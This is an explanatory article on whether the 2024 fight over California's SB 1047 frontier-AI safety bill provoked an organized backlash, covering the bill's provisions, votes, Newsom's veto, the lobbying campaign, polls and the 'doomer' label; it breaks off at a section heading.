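# Did the fight over California's SB 1047 provoke an organized backlash against AI safety regulation?

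## What was SB 1047, and what does the backlash claim say?

Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have placed legal duties on developers of the largest AI models to prevent mass-casualty events and disasters of similar scale. State senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced it in February. Both houses of the legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Since then, members of Congress have tried to stop states from enforcing AI laws, and investors and technology executives have built well-funded political committees to oppose strict AI rules. Some observers trace both developments to the fight over SB 1047. If they are right, trying to pass the bill may have hurt its supporters' cause more than passing it could have helped.

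### Authors and sponsors

In California, a bill's "sponsors" are outside organizations that help to draft it and campaign for it. The office of Senator Scott Wiener, SB 1047's author, named three in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*. They were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of a San Francisco nonprofit that works on catastrophic risk from AI; Encode Justice, a youth-led group that campaigns on AI policy; and Economic Security California Action, whose director, Teri Olle, presented the bill as a way to hold Big Tech accountable for its power. Safety advocates (people who want regulation mainly to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI) were therefore central to the bill, though they had allies with other concerns. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, endorsed it. Wiener called it a light-touch measure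 that wrote into law what the largest companies had already voluntarily promised.

### What the bill required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in its final form, applied to a "covered model", one whose training both used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million in computing power at average cloud prices. A company that fine-tuned a covered model, adjusting its internal parameters by training it on additional data, also became a developer under the bill if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could have revised the operation counts, but the dollar thresholds could change only with inflation. Lawmakers often use proxies of this kind to identify a "frontier model", one of the most capable models of its time. A developer can estimate its computing costs before training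 starts, when it cannot yet know what the model will be able to do.

SB 1047 defined "critical harm" to include mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other harms of comparable gravity also counted, but harm from information an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere did not.

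Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, build the capability to shut it down promptly, and adopt a written safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe how the developer would test for unreasonable risks of critical harm and when it would order a shutdown. The developer had to publish a redacted copy, give the state attorney general the full one on request, and put senior staff in charge of following the protocol. Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and put safeguards in place. The developer could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

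Several of these duties applied to "covered model derivatives", which included unmodified copies and copies that other people had modified after training or combined with other software. The shutdown duty applied only to copies the developer controlled, but the duty to take reasonable care against critical harm had no such limit. This was an obvious concern for companies that publish their models' weights (the numerical parameters that make a model work) for anyone to download.

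Much of the argument over the bill concerned the phrase "reasonable care". Earlier drafts had required "reasonable assurance" from developers, and Wiener accepted the softer wording before the final votes. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of an earlier draft cited a provision of the state's Civil Code that already makes people responsible for injuries caused by a lack of "ordinary care or skill" in managing their property. SB 1047 applied a similar idea to one class of product and listed what courts should consider when judging a developer: the quality of its protocol, whether it had followed the protocol, how the protocol compared with those of other developers, and how rigorously it had investigated the risks.

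The bill also required each developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026, and to have its chief technology officer or someone more senior sign an annual statement of compliance. Developers would have had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. They could not punish employees for reporting violations or prevent them from doing so, and the same protection covered employees who warned of an unreasonable risk of critical harm from a model too small for the bill to cover. Companies that rented out enough computing power to train a covered model would have had to identify their customers. The bill would also have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with seats for the open-source community and the AI industry among others, and started planning for a public computing cluster called CalCompute.

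The attorney general, the bill's main enforcer, could sue for violations and seek damages and court orders. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model just over the bill's $100 million threshold, those maximums would be about $10 million and $30 million.

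News reports tended to simplify the bill. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), for instance, described an attorney general who could hold developers liable if models under their direct control caused harm. Under the bill's text, liability also required a violation of the act, so a developer that had taken reasonable care and met its other duties had a defence. thezvi's *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* slightly understated the bill, summing up the required safeguards as mostly having a policy, disclosing it and then following it. That summary is fair to the protocol sections, but it plays down the ban on releasing an unreasonably dangerous model, which gave the bill much of its force.

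### From introduction to veto

Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024, and legislators amended it ten times before the final vote. FastDemocracy's copy of the legislature's action history, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, lists every recorded vote.

| Date (2024) | Body | Ayes–Noes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 April | Senate Judiciary Committee | 9–0 |
| 23 April | Senate Governmental Organization Committee | 11–0 |
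| 16 May | Senate Appropriations Committee | 5–0 |
| 21 May | Full Senate | 32–1 |
| 18 June | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee | 8–0 |
| 2 July | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 9–1 |
| 15 August | Assembly Appropriations Committee | 11–3 |
| 28 August | Full Assembly | 48–16 |
| 29 August | Full Senate, agreeing to the Assembly's amendments | 30–9 |

Wiener's office announced different figures for the last two votes: 49–15 in the Assembly and, in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, 29–9 in the Senate. The Assembly vote was 48–16, according to the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024), which lists the ayes and noes by name. Assembly members can change a vote by unanimous consent after the count, and one did so on another bill that day. A similar change might explain why the same-day release was off by one, but the journal notes none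 for SB 1047. The official history gives the Senate vote as 30–9.

Only one senator voted against the bill in May, but nine did in August, even though the amendments in between had mostly softened it. The lobbying campaign against the bill also took place during those months, but the vote counts alone cannot show how much it influenced anyone. The legislature let the veto stand. Overriding a veto in California takes two-thirds of each house, and the bill had passed the Senate with 30 votes, more than the 27 needed, but the Assembly with only 48 of the 54 needed, with 15 members not voting.

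The bill reached Newsom's desk on 9 September, and he vetoed it twenty days later. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's threshold. He wrote that a law aimed only at the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be equally or more dangerous. He also criticized the bill for applying strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of whether it made critical decisions, handled sensitive data or ran in a high-risk setting. And he wanted regulation to be based on empirical study of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

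These objections are in tension, since one calls for wider coverage and another for lighter treatment of ordinary uses. Senator Scott Wiener's office made that complaint in reply, and added that companies building an extremely powerful technology now faced no binding restrictions from US policymakers.

On whether states should regulate AI, the question that later divided Washington, Newsom was nonetheless closer to Wiener than to the bill's harshest critics. He agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He rejected the view that California had no role in regulating AI with national security implications, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially while Congress did nothing. He also noted that he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the previous thirty days. The veto blocked one design for regulating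 frontier models but did not end state regulation of AI.

### State law, federal law and campaign money

Under the US Constitution, federal law prevails over conflicting state law, a principle called preemption. Congress can preempt state law expressly in a statute, or a court can find that a state law conflicts with a federal one. Where Congress has not acted, states are mostly free to legislate. In 2024 no federal statute imposed duties like those in SB 1047, and the bill provided that it would yield to any federal law that preempted it. OpenAI and other critics said they would rather have Congress regulate AI safety, according to LAist's *California's big AI regulation bill*, and Wiener said he agreed and probably would not have proposed the bill if Congress had done so. The two sides disagreed about what states should do without a federal law. Opponents of state regulation warn of a "patchwork"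 of differing AI rules across many states, and in 2025 their allies in Congress proposed a moratorium that would have barred states from enforcing AI laws for a fixed number of years.

A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise unlimited sums from companies and individuals and spend them on elections, so long as it does not coordinate its spending with candidates. It must disclose its donors, but those donors can include nonprofits that do not disclose theirs. Leading the Future, a super PAC network that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and others launched in August 2025, supports light federal AI rules. Public First, another network, gets much of its money from the AI developer Anthropic and supports candidates who favour stricter rules.

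### Three versions of the claim

"Backlash" here means lasting, funded political organization against AI safety regulation. An open letter against one bill does not qualify, however many people signed it, unless the signatories went on to organize in this way.

The claim that SB 1047 provoked an organized backlash depends on what would have happened if Wiener had never introduced the bill. People who make this claim tend not to say what they think would have happened, and there are at least three possibilities.

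- **Strong version:** without SB 1047 there would have been no organized opposition. Investors and companies would have grumbled about regulation and spent their political money on other things.
- **Middle version:** an opposition was coming anyway, but the fight speeded it up, shaped its aims or recruited people to it. Without the bill it would have arrived later, or with fewer donors, or with a different idea of its enemy.
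- **Weak version:** SB 1047 served opponents only as an example. Without it the same people would have built the same organizations at about the same time and used some other bill in their speeches.

The middle and weak versions are the hardest to tell apart, because a vivid example can itself recruit supporters. The difference is whether anybody acted differently because of SB 1047. The middle version is right about a donor who gave money only because SB 1047 alarmed them, while the weak version is right about one who had already decided to give and cited the bill when asked why.

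The bill's supporters also deserve more blame if the strong version is true, because it holds that they created their own opponents by pushing SB 1047. Under the weak version, they did not create their opponents and would have faced opposition even if they had dropped the bill.

### Four tests

We can't observe what would have happened in 2024 without the bill, so the evidence has to be indirect. Four kinds of evidence are relevant, and each version of the backlash claim predicts something different.

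| Test | Strong version predicts | Middle version predicts | Weak version predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | No funded opposition before February 2024; organizing begins during the fight or soon after | Some opposition already exists; its pace or scale changes visibly during the fight | Growth follows its earlier course, or jumps after unrelated events such as elections |
| Stated motives | Founders and donors name SB 1047 as the reason they organized | They name it as one of several reasons, or as the moment they joined | They cite it in passing, as one bad bill among many |
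| Continuity of people and money | The bill's opponents go on to build the later organizations, having had no earlier part in AI politics | Veterans of the fight join people who were already active | The later organizers were active beforehand, or played little part in the fight |
| Choice of targets | Campaigns concentrate on laws like SB 1047 and on the people behind it | Frontier safety laws are prominent among several targets | Campaigns go after state AI laws of every kind |

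An organization founded after a bill was not necessarily founded because of it. Leading the Future launched more than ten months after the veto, with a presidential election in between. The bill's opponents had also won, and movements often organize after a defeat, when they have something to reverse. Winning could still have spurred them on, either because they learned that political effort works or because both houses had passed a bill they feared, but anyone who believes the strong version of the backlash claim needs to explain why winning led them to spend more.

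Campaign donors' stated motives should be discounted because donors have reasons to present themselves well. A donor may prefer to say they were provoked than that they had planned to influence elections all along. Safety advocates also have an incentive to believe such statements if they thought the bill was a mistake, and to dismiss them if they backed it. Statements from 2024 deserve more weight than recollections from 2026, and remarks made to allies deserve more weight than press releases.

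Overlap between the people who opposed SB 1047 and those who later funded super PACs is weak evidence that the first fight caused the second, because a firm that dislikes AI regulation will do both anyway. Newcomers are more informative. A founder or donor who had no record in AI politics before SB 1047 and a long one afterwards is evidence for the strong or middle version of the claim. A firm that was already lobbying against AI rules in 2023 is evidence against the strong version, however hard it fought the bill.

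Opponents' choice of targets is harder to misrepresent, because money spent against a particular law or candidate leaves a record. An opposition that arose from SB 1047 should care a great deal about its closest successors, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both later laws on frontier models. It should care little about the dozen or so narrower AI laws that Newsom signed in the same month as the veto. If opponents tried to eliminate all of these laws together, they were probably objecting to state regulation of AI in general. Even then, the middle version of the claim could hold if SB 1047 first persuaded them that state legislatures were the threat.

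One well-funded organization already fighting AI safety rules before 7 February 2024 would be enough to refute the strong version. The weak version is much harder to refute, because almost any public statement about SB 1047 can be read as mere illustration. Refuting it would require evidence that people changed what they did during the fight and said so at the time.

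## How did opponents organize against SB 1047 in 2024?

### A quiet start

Opposition to SB 1047 formed late. Wiener published an outline of the bill in September 2023, five months before he introduced it, and asked for comments. Some technology companies disliked the bill from the beginning, but it met little resistance in the Senate, according to Politico's *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (Gardiner and Korte, 2024).

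People online raised the first alarm. From the New World, a newsletter that campaigned against the bill, dated its first warning to about two months before its early summer issue, or around late April or early May. On 20 May Wiener responded to the critics in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (2024), which described a flurry of social media posts "over the past few weeks" and promised a town hall. The full Senate passed the bill the next day, and the online attacks grew worse.

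Opponents may have started slowly because they expected the bill to die on its own. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, came close to admitting this in an August letter to Wiener, saying that she "had not expected" the bill to move quickly and felt obliged to step in now that it had (Lofgren 2024).

### Venture capital joins in

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) ran the most visible campaign. On 19 June it published *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, an interview in which Anjney Midha, one of its general partners, said founders and investors felt "blindsided" and told listeners to read the bill, phone their Assembly member and complain on Twitter (Midha, 2024). He also predicted that if California passed the bill, other states would copy it and "this will be a national battle". Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reported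 that the firm also launched stopsb1047.com, which had a form letter for voters to send to their representatives.

Midha's remark about other states matters for the middle version of the backlash claim because it shows that, during the fight itself, a partner at a16z saw the bill as the first of many state laws. The firm was already involved in AI policy by then. In March 2024, weeks before the online uproar, it had filed comments with a federal agency defending openly published models.

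Y Combinator, the San Francisco startup accelerator, followed on 21 June with a letter to the chairs of two Assembly committees. Gardiner and Korte counted more than 140 startup founders among the signers, while later coverage reported more than 130. Luther Lowe, the accelerator's head of public policy, called it a grassroots letter that had "bubbled up" in under 48 hours and represented "Little Tech", the name Andreessen Horowitz uses for startups and their investors. By then, about half of Y Combinator's companies were working on AI.

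Wiener (2024) replied to Y Combinator and a16z on 1 July, accusing them of "highly inflammatory distortions". He said that Y Combinator was among the first he consulted, in 2023, and that a16z had engaged later. He was still waiting for either firm to propose specific changes. Many founders may still have felt "blindsided", as Midha put it, since they rarely follow the California Legislature, but anyone looking could have found the bill's outline nine months earlier.

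The firm's chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, sent a fourteen-page answer on 2 August. It argued that the bill would burden startups despite its $100 million threshold, because early-stage AI companies "routinely" spent more than that on training (a16z, 2024). Its evidence was that several startups had raised more than $100 million from investors, but this doesn't show that they spent that much training one model. Its better argument about startups was that the version of the bill it addressed set no minimum cost for fine-tuning, so a company could be covered for making enough adjustments to someone else's model, however cheaply. The final bill closed that gap with a $10 million minimum.

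Ramaswamy also made the constitutional argument that a state law is invalid if its burdens on interstate commerce clearly outweigh its local benefits. He wrote that nothing in the bill's text limited covered developers to those doing business in California, whereas Wiener had said that doing business there triggered the duties.

### What would have satisfied the opponents?

Wiener amended the bill repeatedly that summer, and some critics softened their positions. Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, said in June that such regulation was premature. After further amendments, the company wrote to Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", according to Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California*.

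Amendments did not win over most of the venture capitalists and free-market groups, because they objected to the bill's basic design. Midha wanted "zero liability at the model layer," meaning that the law should punish people who misuse a model and not its developer. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, and its allies argued similarly in *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024), acknowledging that supporters had amended the bill in good faith but calling it fundamentally flawed because it regulated how developers build models. Meeting that objection would have required removing most of the bill.

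*California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) reported that Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, had told Bloomberg that venture capitalists would probably oppose the bill "irrespective of its content". He seems to have been right about the firms that wanted no rules on models at all, but his description fit engineers and academics less well. Yacine Jernite, a researcher at Hugging Face, which hosts open models, approved of the aim of holding developers accountable but thought the bill overlooked models trained by public bodies and coalitions of researchers.

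### The large companies and the trade groups

Meta, Google and OpenAI opposed the bill while saying they supported reasonable regulation. Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, wrote to Wiener in June that the bill would "deter AI innovation in California" and discourage companies from releasing open models. Google told lawmakers the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. Local News Matters, which republished CalMatters' account of these letters, noted that the companies had said little about the bill's whistleblower protections. OpenAI mainly argued that Congress should set the rules.

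The companies' opposition complicated one popular criticism of the bill. Midha had called it "blatant regulatory capture", meaning that big firms would use it to shut out small ones. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who supported the bill, pointed out on his blog Astral Codex Ten that three of the biggest firms were now trying to defeat it. Their opposition rules out the idea that they had secretly wanted it. But a rule can hurt large companies and still hurt small ones more. Lawyers for a16z made this version of the argument when they wrote that big companies have "armies of lawyers" and startups do not.

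Trade associations and advocacy groups supplied most of the letters:

- **14 June:** ALEC Action (2024), the lobbying arm of a conservative network of state legislators, wrote to the California Legislature with representatives of eight organizations.
- **Mid-June:** Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group whose founder used to work at Google, opened an online petition.
- **6 August:** The National Venture Capital Association, in a letter cited here as NVCA (2024), lobbied the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee.
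- **27 and 28 August:** R Street's coalition and then Chamber of Progress's, which included NetChoice, TechFreedom and the Bay Area Council, asked Newsom for a veto as the Assembly prepared to vote. Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024) lists the second coalition's members, R Street among them.
- **30 August:** Two national technology trade groups made the same request in a letter published by SIIA (2024), the Software and Information Industry Association.
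- **12 September:** The venture capital association wrote again, this time to Newsom, as NVCA (2024) records.

Chamber of Progress' campaign page, *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, listed many opponents of the bill, including TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and Alliance for the Future.

Some of these groups evidently shared text. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* warned that the bill could "stifle innovation, harm California's economy, and undermine America's global leadership in AI". The venture capital association's August letter contains the same sentence. Sharing text is common in lobbying coalitions and not improper, but it means that the number of letters overstates how many people had independently read the bill and disliked it. Adam Thierer of R Street posted the coalition's letter online, according to Geek News Central's *Little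 Tech brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024), a blog post that reused Politico's headline.

### Fei-Fei Li, Congress and the governor's friends

In August, the opponents gained the support of prominent Democrats. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor sometimes called the "godmother of AI", published an article in Fortune arguing that the bill would badly damage open-source AI, partly through its shutdown requirement. Li had founded a startup, valued at a billion dollars, in which Andreessen Horowitz was an investor. According to an account that Astral Codex Ten quoted, neither Fortune nor the politicians who cited her mentioned this. Her view may well have been sincere, since many academics without such a tie agreed with her, but readers should have been told about her tie to the firm.

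Lofgren wrote to Wiener on 7 August, complaining that the bill addressed hypothetical existential risks and neglected present ones such as misinformation and discrimination. Eight House Democrats from California, including Lofgren, Ro Khanna and Anna Eshoo, repeated this complaint to Newsom in nearly the same words on 15 August. They also argued that developers could not be expected to control what users did with open models, according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024). Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the House, then called the bill "well-intentioned but ill-informed" and "more harmful than helpful", as Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024) reported. She and the eight members cited Li's article.

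Business groups could now cite Democrats in opposing the bill. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited Lofgren's letter and a statement by Khanna in the footnotes of its request for a veto from Newsom.

Wiener (2024) had answered Lofgren on 11 August, writing that the legislature was considering some thirty other AI bills, many of them about the harms she accused him of neglecting, and that several of the companies fighting SB 1047 were also fighting some of those bills. He also objected to critics who dismissed the bill's supporters as "doomers". Wiener later told The New Republic (*The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI*, 2025) that members of Congress had never before lobbied against one of his bills, and he called their argument "bad-faith whataboutism".

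Some of the bill's supporters suspected that Pelosi wanted to weaken a likely rival to her daughter Christine for Pelosi's House seat. Pelosi told KQED, the San Francisco public radio station, that her position had "nothing to do with elections". She could have had both policy and electoral reasons, and no public evidence settles the question.

The evidence of private lobbying is weaker. Astral Codex Ten, relying on anonymous sources among the bill's supporters, wrote that the investor Ron Conway had apparently lobbied against it. Conway was a close ally of Newsom who had rallied technology companies against the 2021 attempt to recall the governor and given $200,000 to fight it. Astral Codex Ten said something similar was probably true of Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, and Garry Tan, the head of Y Combinator. Newsom plausibly listened to his donors, but the account documents no specific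 conversation, and its sources may have been biased because they had just lost the fight over the bill.

Newsom had already sounded doubtful in May, when the campaign was barely under way. At a symposium that month, he warned against chasing "a shiny object" and said that overregulation could put California "in a perilous position". He may have been looking for reasons to veto the bill, in which case the campaign supplied them rather than changing his mind.

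### How large was the campaign?

More than 150 organizations and individuals opposed SB 1047, and opponents outnumbered supporters by more than 3 to 1 in a tally from a Senate analysis that Pluribus News reported. The opponents included AI companies, venture capital firms, trade groups, members of Congress and London Breed, the mayor of San Francisco.

A tally like this measures how well each side organized its allies. It counts a think tank and a multinational equally, and some names on the opposing side overlapped. For instance, a partner at a16z and a senior director of Chamber of Progress signed a separate *Open Letter* asking Newsom for a veto, alongside academics and independent programmers. Landon Klein of the Future of Life Institute, which backed the bill, said the venture capital industry had activated a network of AI companies.

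OpenAI hired its first Sacramento lobbyist in spring 2024, according to a CalMatters story carried by KQED. The hire is not clear evidence of mobilization against SB 1047, because the story mentions it while discussing a different bill, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 2930, which would have regulated discrimination by automated systems. OpenAI lobbied on both. California's lobbying reports do not show whether SB 1047 was the reason either. Employers disclose their total spending for the quarter and the bills they lobbied on, without dividing the money among the bills, so there is no official figure for what opponents spent against SB 1047.

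Nearly 100 companies, including Pfizer, Bumble and Blue Shield of California, opposed AB 2930, and Bauer-Kahan shelved it after a Senate committee cut it down. A bill to fine social media companies for harming children also died that session after technology firms lobbied against it. Industry would have fought AI regulation in California in 2024 even without SB 1047. The fight over Wiener's bill differed because venture capitalists and startup founders also took part and because more of it happened in public.

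### The polls

The first poll, conducted in June by David Binder Research for the Center for AI Safety, the bill's main sponsor, found that 77 percent of likely voters supported SB 1047. Opponents then released their own poll. Astral Codex Ten caricatured its question as asking whether voters wanted a horrible bill that would devastate innovation by creating a giant bureaucracy. That is unfair as a quotation, but the underlying complaint was that the question included the opponents' predictions in its description of the bill.

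Supporters then arranged a poll with a question that people from both sides had helped write. With that wording, Californians favoured the bill by 62 to 25, and it had the support of majorities or pluralities of Democrats, Republicans, young and old people, and technology workers.

The results differed mainly because few voters knew anything about the bill. Most respondents first heard it described in the poll question, so their answers depended largely on the wording. The joint poll is the most credible of the three because each side could remove the other's loaded phrases. It suggests that supporters' friendlier wording had also increased approval, although the bill had changed since June. But 62 percent approval of a paragraph read out by a pollster is weak support. A governor could infer from it that signing the bill would not anger voters, but could learn very little about whether they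 would remember a veto.

A campaign by firms, investors and their allies had defeated a bill that, according to the joint result, most people liked when they heard a neutral description of it.

### Would developers have gone to jail?

Y Combinator claimed in a letter that under the bill "AI software developers could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse". The claim was based on a requirement that developers certify facts about their models to the state "under penalty of perjury", which Chamber of Progress said carries up to four years in prison in California. In the version Chamber of Progress attacked, a developer had to declare that a model lacked hazardous capabilities and would not come close to having them. By August, the text a16z quoted required developers to describe the critical harms the model might reasonably cause and assess whether the safety protocol might fail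 to prevent them.

Wiener replied that perjury means knowingly lying under oath, on a safety certificate just as on a driving licence application, and that an honest mistake or a wrong prediction doesn't qualify. He was right about the law, and a16z's lawyers called him "generally correct". They argued more narrowly that an executive who must swear to the size of uncertain future risks cannot know which omissions a prosecutor might later call wilful. Companies would therefore hire lawyers to list every imaginable danger, they said, and the lists would be useless.

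That is a reasonable criticism of a drafting choice. DeepLearning.AI, the education company founded by AI researcher Andrew Ng, made a similar point in *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, asking how a team could swear to meeting standards that experts disputed. But this criticism does not justify the sentence in Y Combinator's letter that described failing to foresee misuse as a crime. Legislators removed the perjury penalty before the final votes, so the bill that reached Newsom required only a signed statement of compliance.

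### Would the bill have put a "kill switch" in open models?

The bill required a developer, before training a covered model, to "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown". Opponents called this a kill switch. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can run a copy on their own machines, and the company cannot shut it down. If the duty still applied after release, nobody could lawfully publish the weights of a covered model.

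Wiener said in May, July and August that the shutdown duty ended when the model left the developer's possession, and that he had amended the bill to make this "crystal clear". Ramaswamy disagreed, arguing that the amended text's words about a developer's control applied only to covered model derivatives, so the original model had to have a shutdown capability whoever held it. He also objected that a developer cannot be sure before training whether a model will be covered, and that hackers could exploit a built-in shutdown mechanism.

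His point about the bill's wording deserved an answer because the drafting was loose, but his reading of what the legislature intended was strained. The final bill limited the shutdown duty to copies that the developer controlled, so by the time Newsom had to decide, the claim that SB 1047 would require a remote off-switch in published models was false.

Meta's concern about liability was stronger than the "kill switch" claim, and it remained valid after the amendments because the duty of reasonable care still covered versions of a model that other people had modified. Opponents could have campaigned on liability alone, but the "kill switch" claim was more memorable, and supporters spent much of the summer rebutting it.

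The bill's defenders found it easier to refute a third claim, made by Midha, that developers would have to prove their models "can't possibly" be used for hazardous purposes. Lovely pointed out in *Lies and deception*, a hostile account of a16z's campaign, that the bill at the time required "reasonable assurance" and stated that this did not mean certainty.

### The sponsors' surprise

In July, Wiener told Goldman, "I did not appreciate how toxic the division is," and compared the fight to the one between the Jets and the Sharks in *West Side Story*. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice said his group tried to focus on "super-reasonable issues", so he had not expected such a massive counter-offensive from opponents. After Pelosi and the House members intervened, Gandhi called it "frankly surprising" in *Setting the Record Straight* that a gridlocked Congress would obstruct a state.

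These statements date from the fight, when the sponsors had a reason to play up the other side's aggression but no defeat to explain yet. They suggest that Wiener and his allies had planned for ordinary lobbying over details. Wiener praised some of the industry's hired lobbyists for engaging constructively. He and his allies had not planned for venture capitalists with podcasts, form letters and large online followings, who did not need to negotiate and did not particularly want to. Gandhi's own explanation was that liability is "alien to tech".

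### Who stayed active

The veto did not send everyone home. These participants kept working on AI policy, on one side or the other:

| Participant | Part in the 2024 fight | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz | Podcast, campaign website, legal reply to Wiener | Helped to launch Leading the Future in August 2025 |
| OpenAI | Opposed the bill, preferring federal rules | Its president, Greg Brockman, helped to launch Leading the Future; the company subpoenaed a lawyer at Encode over SB 53 |
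| Meta | Letters defending open models | Lobbied to block state AI laws, according to that lawyer, Nathan Calvin |
| Zoe Lofgren | Letters to Wiener and Newsom | Praised the veto and called for federal action |
| Fei-Fei Li | Fortune article | Served on the working group that Newsom set up after the veto, whose report informed SB 53 |
| Scott Wiener | Author of the bill | Wrote SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025 |
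| Encode (then Encode Justice) | Co-sponsor | Worked on SB 53 |

In the week of the veto, Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington advocacy group led by former congressman Brad Carson, wrote to Nancy Pelosi and other members of Congress who had opposed the bill. It urged them to pass the parts they had said they liked, such as whistleblower protections (MacKenzie, *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*). Dean Ball, a prominent critic of the bill and then a policy writer at the Mercatus Center, suggested breaking it into smaller pieces on audits, transparency and whistleblowers.

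The trade associations also stayed active, but they were lobbying groups before Wiener wrote the bill, so their later work is weak evidence of the bill's effects. Conway, Hoffman and Pelosi are harder to classify. They made statements or reportedly lobbied in private, neither of which amounts to joining a lasting organization.

Martin Casado, a general partner at a16z who had been one of the bill's loudest critics, said in December 2024 that he no longer wanted to drive the conversation about AI regulation, according to Brice (2024), *A16z’s Martin Casado says he doesn’t want to drive the AI regulation conversation anymore*.

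## How did "doomer" become a political label, and did SB 1047 spread it?

People had been using "doomer" in arguments about AI policy for more than a year when Wiener complained in August 2024 that critics were dismissing the bill's supporters with the word. It started as internet slang for anyone fatalistic about climate change, overpopulation or the future in general. Applied to AI, it means a person who thinks the technology could cause a catastrophe, but those who use it usually also imply that the person's beliefs are extreme or paid for, or that the person stands to gain from regulation. An opposition movement benefits from having a label for its opponents, so the middle version of the backlash claim would gain support if SB 1047 supplied this one.

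### Andreessen's two essays

Marc Andreessen (2023), a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, laid out most of the argument in *Why AI Will Save the World* on 6 June 2023, eight months before Wiener introduced the bill. He borrowed an idea economists use to explain Prohibition, in which "Baptists" sincerely wanted to ban alcohol and "bootleggers" wanted the ban because they made money from it. In AI, he wrote, the Baptists are people who honestly believe the technology may kill everyone, and the bootleggers are chief executives who want rules that would shield them from startups and open-source competitors. He expected the bootleggers to win, citing the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed after the financial crisis and which, he said, the big banks had co-opted and outgrown.

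He then questioned the Baptists' motives. He suggested that those who build AI talk about danger because it makes their work sound important. He described the whole profession of AI safety experts, ethicists and risk researchers as "paid to be doomers". He also said that concern about AI risk had turned into an apocalyptic "cult", whose rich donors had until recently included Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. He had said earlier that the true believers would pass a polygraph test, but the only difference he gave between them and the cynics was that the cynics had salaries or grants.

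Andreessen also made arguments that did not depend on anyone's motives. He wrote that AI has no goals because it is not alive, and that people who predict extinction never say what would prove them wrong. He agreed with one of the five fears he discussed, that criminals, terrorists and hostile governments would use AI to do harm. Much of what SB 1047 was meant to prevent was harm of this kind.

In 2023 Andreessen used "doomers" for people worried about hate speech, misinformation or lost jobs, as well as for safety advocates. Gordon (2023), *‘Don’t let the thought police suppress A.I.,’ argues Marc Andreessen*, repeated the word in the business magazine Fortune the day after his essay appeared. Later that month Andreessen told a podcast that he had written the essay because a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI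 will save the*). So by mid-2023 the head of a venture capital firm was already writing against AI regulation with federal lawmakers in mind.

Andreessen published a second essay, the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", on 16 October 2023. In a passage quoted by 404 Media, he listed "existential risk" among the names of a sixty-year "demoralization campaign" against technology, alongside sustainability, tech ethics, and trust and safety. He wrote that his enemies were bad ideas and not bad people, which was gentler than the June essay. But he also called any pause on AI that leads to preventable deaths "a form of murder", according to Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023). Axios added that he had influence with Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and was due at Schumer's forum on AI eight days later.

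### Accelerationists and effective altruists

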